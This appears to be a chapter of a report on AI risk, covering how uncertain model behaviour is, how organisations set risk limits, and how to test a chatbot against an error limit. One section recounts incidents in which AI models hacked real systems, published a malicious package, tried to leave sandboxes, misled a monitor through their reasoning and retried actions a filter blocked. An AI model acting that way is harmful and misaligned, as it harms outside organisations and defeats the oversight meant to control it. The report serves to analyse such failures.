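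*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 as agents, running each five times on each of 165 general tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Calibration, robustness to changed conditions and compliance with rules generally improved with model size, but overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. Many models still did worse with reworded instructions. On the general tasks, confidence was no better a guide to whether a model had succeeded in newer models than in older ones, and in some of the latest it was a worse one.

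Smaller models were often at least as consistent between runs as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to do a task and so varies more. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that a weak model can score well on their measure of consistent outcomes by failing every time. A model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect score of 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36.

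### What a model is able to do

It can become harder to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability as the model improves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced a new version of its safety policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a model was low. But the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

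A test becomes less useful as more harmless models pass it. Suppose a developer believes that a new model has a 30% chance of being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and that any model with this ability would pass a certain quiz. A pass would raise the estimate to 90% if only 5% of harmless models passed the quiz, but only to 35% if 80% did. A fail would still rule the ability out, but fails become rare as models learn more biology.

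Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. If a trial takes a year and a stronger model appears every four months, the results describe a model three generations old. Results that show danger are still useful, because a newer model can probably do whatever the old one could. Reassuring results don't carry over in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, but this is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

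Anthropic's account is good evidence that this uncertainty rose as its models improved, though the company had a reason to stress how hard the measurement is, because it was explaining why it was changing its own rules. The uncertainty need not keep rising, since it is greatest when a model is close to having the ability in question. A developer can be nearly sure that a very weak model can't help with a weapon, and a trial would clearly show the ability in a strong enough model. By then, however, developers may be unsure whether the model has a more advanced ability.

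Safeguards can also hide a model's ability from outsiders. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which the model's safeguards blocked many questions. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% if an older model answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% if they counted as failures. Neither score measures only Claude Fable 5's knowledge. Anthropic can avoid this problem by testing a model without its safeguards, so in this case outsiders are more uncertain than the developer.

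### How much do tests cover?

The premise that more capable systems have more uses is easy to support. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 and now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Ziosi and colleagues write that what the most advanced systems can do depends on how requests are worded and on the tools and other software people connect to them. They also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

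But a system that can do more things may vary less on any one of them. In Shen's tests, 10 of the 11 models followed the required answer format more than 96% of the time, while the smallest Llama model did so only 27.7% of the time. For a company that needs replies in a fixed format, that small model would be the least predictable of the group.

The number of possible conditions grows much faster than anyone's capacity to test them. An agent with ten tools, each of which may be on or off, has 1,024 possible setups, and one with 20 tools has about a million. A developer with time for 10,000 tests could try every setup of the first agent several times, but less than 1% of the second agent's setups.

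The developer can still know as much about ordinary use. The accuracy of a random sample depends on how many cases it contains, and hardly at all on how many cases exist. As in the earlier example, 299 tests without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, whether there are a thousand possible setups or a million. The tests must have the same mix of conditions as real use. Wide use makes that mix easier to obtain, because a million users will quickly expose a product's common failures. A developer may therefore know more about the average performance of a popular, capable model than of an obscure, weak one.

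Sampling helps much less with rare conditions, uses that begin only after the tests, and attackers who search for the conditions in which a model fails. The smaller share of tested conditions matters mainly in these cases.

### Conditions that nobody tested

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, all built by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left the models online.

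In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most users of the Python programming language install packages. To open an account, it used a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

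Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third, an internal research model, stopped when it realised it was on the real internet. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random sample of a million records would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. But in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because none of them mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality in an exercise that had no permitted solution.

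The company also found it hard to explain the behaviour afterwards. In July it reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The same written reasoning misled one of its automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

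This supports the premise that untested conditions can hide serious harm. It is weaker evidence that the problem grows steadily with capability, as Anthropic's simulations of eight models show. The table shows the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise, and the share in which it tried to leave a restricted environment (a sandbox) during other technical work.

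| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. A model that said its surroundings were simulated was also correct. Even so, the newest models did better than Mythos 5 on both tests, and attempts to leave the sandbox generally became less common in newer models.

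Anthropic suspects that its own choices contributed to the results for Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model, one with tasks designed to teach it to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It released the version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found it more usable. Safety tests had shown only a small difference between the two, within the usual variation. The company now considers the decision a mistake.

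The irregular results also create uncertainty about how the next model will behave. The first four models had rates of harmful action between 21% and 39%, which gave little reason to expect 82% from the next. Anthropic expects testing to become harder as models improve, because they may recognise tests and behave better during them, or act in ways too sophisticated for a simulation to reproduce.

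### Effects on society

Forecasts give some idea of how well people anticipate what more capable systems will bring. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI researchers and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
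|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
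| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet, according to Todd |

Todd found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic and that nearly everyone else expected too little. Other comparisons are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario they had helped to write, in which AI advances very quickly. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

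Forecasters have often been wrong about the speed of progress, in both directions, but that doesn't show that their uncertainty is growing, because none of these comparisons measures whether errors are larger now than when models were weaker. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected two mistakes. He had given too much weight to a return to the slower trend from before 2024, and he had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

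The last row of the table illustrates that knowing what a model can do is different from knowing how it will affect society. Forecasters were wrong by decades about mathematical ability but about right on the economy. The economic question was easier, since it asked only whether a large change would come within a year or two. The same forecasters could be badly wrong about the next ten years.

More capable systems may also help people to predict such effects. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting systems. The professionals' lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, which is too small to be statistically significant. It is less clear how well AI systems forecast unusual questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of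 conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a conditional forecast of how much harm the release would cause.

### Is the uncertainty built in?

Touzet and colleagues expect a lack of knowledge to remain characteristic of AI as long as developers build it as they do now. One reason, noted earlier, is that developers have no design from which to predict a model's behaviour. They also cite the technology's short history, large gaps in risk analysis, and outside researchers' limited access to models.

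Only the missing design is inherent to the method. The other sources of uncertainty can shrink as experience grows, analysts fill gaps, and developers open their records to outsiders. After the 2026 incidents, for example, Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR wide access to its records and staff for an investigation.

People can learn a lot about a system by testing it, even without a readable design. Because new applicants resemble past ones, a lender may know a neural network's error rate well even if it cannot explain individual predictions. A readable design would help most with behaviour in conditions that nobody can test. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, might eventually replace such a design, but so far it offers limited help. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5 this way, it found only weak evidence that the model's written statements did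 not match its internal state.

The lack of a readable design explains why uncertainty is high better than why it might rise with capability, because small language models lack one too. For uncertainty to rise with capability, something else has to increase as well, such as the number of untested conditions or the speed at which new models replace old ones.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list the harms that the most advanced AI might cause, a condition they call "radical uncertainty". This is a deeper uncertainty than that of Knight's manufacturer, who could list what might happen but didn't know the probabilities. Standard probability theory assigns numbers to events that people can describe and tell apart, so it can't be applied without such a list. People make matters worse by judging future dangers only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius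 problem.

One reply is that we can assign a probability to a broadly described outcome without listing every way it might happen. An insurer, for example, could estimate the chance that AI will contribute to losses of more than $10 billion next year. Carpenter and colleagues themselves mention that some theorists, including de Finetti, did not accept the standard theory's requirements. But as in the earlier malware example, the insurer's estimate would have little evidence behind it, and it wouldn't tell a developer which safeguard to build.

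Radical uncertainty is also not necessarily permanent. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared terms, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose similar work for AI, in which some people write detailed scenarios of previously unimagined events and others estimate their likelihood and cost.

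New abilities make possible some events that nobody has imagined, while scenarios and incidents bring others to light. Radical uncertainty grows with capability only if new abilities add unimagined events faster than scenarios and incidents reveal them. Nobody can count unimagined events, so the balance can't be measured directly, but surprises give a rough indication. For example, Anthropic had seen recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before the 2026 incidents, so the kind of failure was familiar, but it had not foreseen the setting or how serious the consequences could be.

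### Capability, autonomy and access

The most secure of the four premises is that the worst possible harm grows as models become more capable. A model that can't write working malware can't damage other computers with it, whatever anyone asks it to do. But ability only sets an upper limit on harm. The actual harm also depends on what the model can reach, how many people use it and whether anyone checks its work.

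These factors may explain more of the rise in risk than capability does. Anthropic believes the 2026 incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. One incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so even a much older model could do damage once it had internet access. When Anthropic ran the models through the same exercises in simulation, the more advanced ones did not consistently behave worse.

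Autonomy matters in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person who checks the assistant's work limits the harm, as the editor did in the charity example. More users supply more evidence about common errors, but they also repeat any unknown error more often.

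However, capability is hard to separate from these other causes. People give a system more freedom because it has become capable enough to use that freedom. Some harms require no access, because a person can carry out a model's instructions for making a weapon. A capable model may also find ways around its restrictions. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again. But the changes it made were simple, and Anthropic thinks the filter would have been broadly successful.

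Uncertainty and risk can therefore rise together because of how people use capable systems, even when each answer has become more reliable. A company that replaces a chatbot with a stronger model, but keeps the same permissions and human review, may well be able to predict its results better. If the better results persuade the company to let the model issue refunds without review, it won't yet know how the model behaves with that permission, and its records of reviewed answers will be only a partial guide.

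## Risk appetite, risk tolerance and thresholds

A company that wants to let a chatbot issue refunds without review has to decide how much loss it is willing to risk. Risk managers use six related terms for decisions like this:

- Risk capacity is the most loss an organisation could bear and still survive.
- Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims.
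- Risk tolerance is the measurable limit that applies the appetite to one activity or system.
- A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk at which a set action must follow, such as switching the system off.
- A warning indicator is a measurement that shows when the organisation is getting close to a limit.
- Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

Risk appetite should be smaller than risk capacity. In draft principles for banks, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2013), an international body that makes recommendations on financial regulation, defined appetite as the risk a firm is willing to assume "within its risk capacity" to achieve its objectives. According to the FSB, a review earlier that year had recommended common definitions to help banks and their supervisors communicate.

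Standards bodies and regulators still use these terms differently. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This is closer to risk appetite than to a measurable limit.

*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible, whereas they accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. ONR also uses "risk" to mean only the chance of harm, not its severity.

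### Who chooses the limit

According to *ERM and Risk Appetite* (Boultwood and Duncan, 2025), the board or chief executive of most companies approves the main thresholds in advance. The person responsible for each risk then monitors it and must alert senior leaders when it crosses a threshold. NIST describes a similar division of work, in which an organisation's governing body sets the policies that direct its risk tolerance, senior leaders set the tone for risk management, and managers fit the technical work to those policies.

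Boultwood and Duncan would also let senior leaders raise the appetite if they find no way to reduce a risk, or think they can accept it for a time. This is realistic, but it can let leaders raise the limit to match whatever risk the organisation is already taking. The limit is firmer if only the board can raise it and has to record why.

In some industries a regulator sets the outer limit, and the public may have a say. Britain's limits on nuclear risk began with a public inquiry into a proposed power station, Sizewell B. The inquiry's 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the HSE did so in 1988 (HSE, 1988). The HSE later extended the approach to other industries. Its consultation on that change drew more than 150 responses, according to the HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

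Setting a limit requires a value judgement. Tests might show that a chatbot answers one question in 1,000 wrongly, but they can't show whether that is good enough. Under the British limits, for example, the highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A death is equally bad in either case, and no experiment could have discovered the tenfold difference. It presumably reflects a view about fairness, since workers earn a wage from the dangerous activity and people living nearby may get little from it.

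Evidence still narrows the choice of limit. If a board learns that its staff make more mistakes than a proposed limit would allow, it may decide that the limit is too strict, but in doing so it also judges that the staff's error rate was acceptable.

### What NIST leaves open

NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says an organisation should follow any existing limits set by law, regulation or industry norms. Where there are none, the organisation should define a "reasonable" tolerance, then use the framework to manage its risks and document how it does so. NIST doesn't say what makes a tolerance reasonable. It argues that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how an AI system is used, that organisations differ in their priorities and resources, and that tolerances change over time.

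NIST comes closest to setting a limit when it describes unacceptable risk. It says that if severe harm is happening, significant harm is imminent or "catastrophic risks are present", developers and users should safely stop until they can manage the risk. NIST does not say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present". Read literally, the guidance would stop a project over even a tiny chance of catastrophe, but a looser reading lets the organisation decide how large the chance must be.

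NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low. It concedes that where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be ready to use. NIST is revising its framework.

A voluntary framework that covers both hospitals and games studios could hardly set one risk threshold for everybody. But without one, the organisation that stands to gain from the system decides how much risk is acceptable.

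### How organisations derive a limit

An organisation's risk capacity is the most risk it can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique for working it out. All of the organisation's activities share the same capacity. If it could survive a loss of £3 million and runs ten AI systems, capping the loss from each at £300,000 would keep the total within capacity even if all ten failed together. Capacity doesn't show how much of that £3 million the organisation should be willing to lose, and it leaves out losses to other people.

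An organisation can also compare costs and benefits, paying for each safeguard that prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose a chatbot's wrong answers cost £50 each on average. A check that costs £30,000 a year and prevents 720 of them saves £36,000, so it is worth buying. A second check that costs £50,000 a year and prevents 400 more saves only £20,000, so it is not worth adding. Governments do similar calculations for deaths. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* describes cost-benefit analysis as a way to estimate how much society wants to spend on preventing deaths, and recommends involving the public as well. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the method is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can price.

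Comparing a new system with existing practice avoids putting a price on harm. European transport regulation, for example, uses the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. A company could similarly require a chatbot to make no more mistakes than its staff. NIST points out that such baselines are hard to set because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. A chatbot might make fewer mistakes than staff, but make some that no employee would.

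The baseline can also drift. Ziosi and colleagues report that some AI developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with competitors' models. They warn that the total risk could grow unnoticed. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can almost double after seven releases.

British law requires employers to reduce risks to health and safety to a level as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to judge this, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no formula. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten between cost and benefit, which comes from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. Suppose a guard for a warehouse robot costs £50,000 and would prevent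 injuries valued at £20,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but with a factor of ten the employer would have to buy it at any price up to about £200,000.

ALARP therefore requires operators to keep improving safety, and the required level of safety rises when someone invents a cheaper safeguard. ONR expects operators to start from recognised good practice and then ask whether they could reasonably do more. This duty applies even to risks that are already very low.

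### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such condition should have an average probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight-hour.

The figure dates from the design of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that the chance of a catastrophe from all of Concorde's systems together should be below 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total,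 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

The limit therefore combines past accident data with a convenient assumption and a judgement about how safe a new aircraft should be. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and a favourable calculation isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Ziosi and colleagues say that the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but the FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

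The British nuclear limits apply to people rather than equipment. The table's figures come from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft. A risk between the two levels is tolerable, provided the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable, or low priority for inspectors, below |
|---|---|---|
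| Death of one worker, from all causes at work | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Accident at a site that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Comparing the aviation and nuclear limits requires knowing how long people are exposed. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being on board during one of these failures, which is within Britain's tolerable band.

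Crossing a limit doesn't always stop the activity. Most of ONR's levels are policy, not law, and some stores of nuclear material can't be shut down. ONR lets an operator continue above the unacceptable level only if there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and it expects the operator to have a plan for reducing it later. An organisation can usually switch a chatbot off, so it has less justification for running one above a limit.

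Advanced AI has a shorter accident record than aviation or nuclear power, and the developers of the most capable models mostly set their limits by what a model can do instead of by the risk itself.

### A limit for a customer chatbot

Suppose an organisation plans to use a chatbot to answer 2.4 million customer questions a year. A materially wrong answer, meaning one that leads to a loss, costs £50 on average. The organisation could survive a loss of £3 million. Its staff currently answer the same questions and make a material mistake in 1 out of 800, which costs £150,000 a year. The board wants the chatbot to do better than the staff and decides to accept losses of £120,000 a year. The board could have justified £100,000 or £140,000 just as well.

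At £50 each, £120,000 allows 2,400 wrong answers out of 2.4 million, or 1 in 1,000. The board sets a warning level at half that rate, 1 in 2,000. If errors reach the warning level, the manager in charge must find the cause and report it. If they reach the limit of 1 in 1,000, staff take over the questions until someone fixes the problem.

Suppose the chatbot alone gives three wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and an automatic check catches 80% of them. The last row of the table adds the £30,000 check described earlier.

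| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers a year | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 3 | 7,200 | £360,000 |
| **Limit** | **1** | **2,400** | **£120,000** |
| Chatbot with one check | 0.6 | 1,440 | £72,000 |
| **Warning level** | **0.5** | **1,200** | **£60,000** |
| Chatbot with both checks | 0.3 | 720 | £36,000 |

With one check, the residual risk is within the limit but above the warning level, so the manager has to act. The second check brings the risk below the warning level and saves more than it costs. The check would be worth buying even if the board had set a looser limit, because a limit is the most risk the organisation will accept, not a target.

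The right limit depends on how serious the errors are. If the aviation figure of 1 in a billion applied to each answer, the chatbot would be allowed one mistake in about 400 years, and the organisation would spend a very large sum to avoid losses of £50.

The limit on the error rate is valid only under the assumptions used to set it. If customers ask twice as many questions, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 costs £240,000, so the limit has to fall to 1 in 2,000. If the average loss per error turns out to be £80, the limit has to fall to 1 in 1,600. The organisation should therefore monitor the number of questions and the average loss per error as well as the error rate.

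Boultwood and Duncan prefer indicators that look ahead. Complaints reveal errors that have already done harm, whereas a rise in questions about a product missing from the chatbot's reference documents may warn of errors to come. The organisation also needs a minimum for useful answers, because a chatbot could avoid all errors by refusing every question. Boultwood and Duncan's invented example sets both a minimum of 2% and a maximum of 5% for a firm's staff turnover.

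All of this requires the organisation to test how often the chatbot is wrong. The warning level gives it time to respond when errors increase, but it still needs a safety margin to allow for mistakes in its estimate of the error rate.

### Harms that do not fit the calculation

An overall error rate can hide discrimination. Suppose 5% of the questions come from customers writing in a second language, and the chatbot answers 1 in 100 of them wrongly. That makes 1,200 wrong answers. If everyone else also receives 1,200, their rate is 1 in 1,900, and the total of 2,400 still meets the limit. A separate limit for each group would expose the gap, but it wouldn't show how large a gap is fair, or whether £50 is a sensible price for unequal treatment. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to capture even with rough, non-numerical estimates.

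An annual limit on expected loss can also permit a risk of rare disaster. Suppose there is a 0.3% chance each year that the chatbot leaks customer records and costs the organisation £10 million. This adds only £30,000 to the expected annual loss, so with one check the total is £102,000, still under the limit. Yet a single leak would cost more than three times what the organisation could survive. The organisation needs a separate limit for losses of that size, much as ONR has separate levels for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The 0.3% is also far less certain than the ordinary error rate. ONR observes that rare, severe accidents are harder to quantify than frequent, minor ones because there is usually little experience of them.

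Deliberate attacks are even harder to express as a rate, because an attacker looks for the questions that make the chatbot fail. ONR doesn't use its numerical framework for security, because it considers an intelligent adversary's plans unsuited to numerical estimates. Instead, it assesses the current threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and what an attack could do.

The calculation may leave out other people's losses too. Suppose the £50 covers the organisation's refunds and staff time, but each wrong answer also costs a customer £150 that they never get back. At the limit, customers would lose £360,000 a year. If the board counted their losses as well, each error would cost £200, and the £120,000 limit would allow only 600 errors, or 1 in 4,000 answers. Insurance might bring the organisation's own losses back within its appetite, but it wouldn't reduce the number of wrong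 answers.

For harms that are difficult to measure, the FSB recommends written statements alongside numerical limits. The chatbot's owner could state that the chatbot must never close an account or disclose personal data without human approval. Some organisations go further and declare zero tolerance. Boultwood and Duncan give the example of a bank with zero tolerance for the death of a worker. This makes more sense as a promise never to treat a death as a normal part of doing business than as a literal limit, which would prevent the bank from employing anyone.

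Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to combine such different risks into one decision, including whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a whole system. Setting a separate limit for each risk and requiring the chatbot to meet all of them is the more cautious answer, because lower losses from routine errors then cannot offset discrimination.

### Can an organisation have an appetite for other people's risk?

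One can object that a company, unlike an investor risking their own savings, has no right to a risk appetite when it takes the profit and strangers suffer the harm. The American Civil Liberties Union raised a related concern about a 2022 draft of NIST's framework, asking NIST to acknowledge that organisations seek profits and that tolerance of risk varies within unequal societies. It also asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all.

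One reply is that everybody imposes risks on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and a rule against imposing any risk without consent would stop almost all activity. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* makes a similar point, that people have to balance safety against the benefits they would otherwise lose. This shows that some imposed risks are permissible, but not that whoever imposes them may choose the level. Drivers, for example, have to obey speed limits that they don't set themselves.

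A better answer is for a regulator to limit how much risk a company may impose, so that the company's appetite only affects its choices within that limit. This works fairly well for aircraft and nuclear plants. But a regulator can also misjudge what people would accept, and public consultation is only a partial remedy. Many of the responses to the HSE's consultation combined the views of several interested parties, and people who never heard of a consultation haven't consented to its result. Many uses of AI have no numerical public limit, and NIST leaves the organisation to define what is reasonable.

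Consent and compensation can justify some of the remaining risk. The chatbot's owner could tell customers that it makes mistakes, offer them a human instead, and repay the £150 that each error costs them. The owner would then bear the full £200 cost of each error, so its own budget would require the stricter limit of 1 in 4,000. However, customers who never notice an error won't claim, and no payment can make up for a death.

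If a company refuses to state any appetite for harm to others, its chatbot will still make mistakes, and nobody outside the company will know how many the company considers acceptable. A published limit at least gives customers and regulators something to challenge.

The objection is therefore a reason not to let a company set a limit alone when the harm to others could be severe, but it doesn't rule out stated limits. It applies most strongly to a general-purpose model that could help someone write malware, because the developer can't ask every potential victim for consent and might not be able to compensate them all.

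## Deciding when the probability of harm is unknown

The chatbot's limit is 1 wrong answer in 1,000, but the organisation can only estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose staff mark 2,000 test answers and find one mistake. The estimated error rate is 0.05%, which is half the limit, but a chatbot with a much higher rate could also have made only one mistake by luck. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.24%. If the true rate were that high, there would be only a 5% chance of finding one mistake or fewer. The chatbot therefore meets the limit if the organisation uses the estimate, but not if it uses the upper bound.

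### Testing against a limit

If the organisation compares the estimate with the limit, it will accept up to two mistakes in 2,000 answers, and a chatbot with twice the permitted error rate will pass 24% of the time. If it uses the upper bound, no chatbot can pass a test of this size, because even 2,000 correct answers give an upper bound of 0.15%, which is above the limit.

The 0.15% comes from the rule of three: if a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/*n*. A system with failure probability *p* passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug companies use it for side effects that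 did not occur in a trial, although it can make some of them look more common than they are.

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the chatbot needs about 3,000 answers without a mistake, or about 4,700 with one. With both of the checks described earlier, its true error rate is 0.03%, which is below the limit, but it has only a 41% chance of giving 3,000 correct answers in a row. A test of about 10,500 answers that allows five mistakes would pass it 90% of the time. With one check, the true rate is 0.06%, and the organisation would need about 42,000 answers for the same chance of a pass. A system whose true error rate is well below the limit therefore needs far fewer test answers to show that it complies.

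But an upper bound is a poor forecast. The organisation would expect to lose about £285,000 a year using the bound of 0.24%, but £60,000 using the estimate of 0.05%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and so recommends combining the test result with other evidence and keeping the full range of uncertainty.

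The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 test questions cover 300 topics in ten wordings each, and for each topic the chatbot gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. The test then amounts to 300 trials, and the bound is 1%, ten times the limit. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. They recommend that assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that more successful tests may then stop adding confidence, unless other evidence rules out the pessimistic explanations for a perfect record.

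A failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. No failures in 20 trials gives an upper bound of 14% on the true rate, and none in 20,000 gives 0.015%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers counted different things in their reported results. One OpenAI result was based on repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result was based on the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Such figures cannot be used directly in the rule of three.

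### Limits too low to test

Very low limits take a lot of work to verify under the rule of three. A limit of 1 in a million would require 3 million correct answers, more than the chatbot gives in a year. At two minutes each, marking them would take a person 100,000 hours.

Testing aircraft software for long enough to show that it is sufficiently reliable is impractical. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a subjectivist starting point. Someone who knows only that a system has run for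 a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of lasting as long again. To give it an even chance of running safely for a billion hours, they would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that after a billion simulated hours, the main worry is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results is right. They saw three honest options when nobody can verify that a system meets a limit. An organisation can use the system with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly set a looser limit for its first years. Choosing a looser limit is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they preferred that to overstating the technical evidence.

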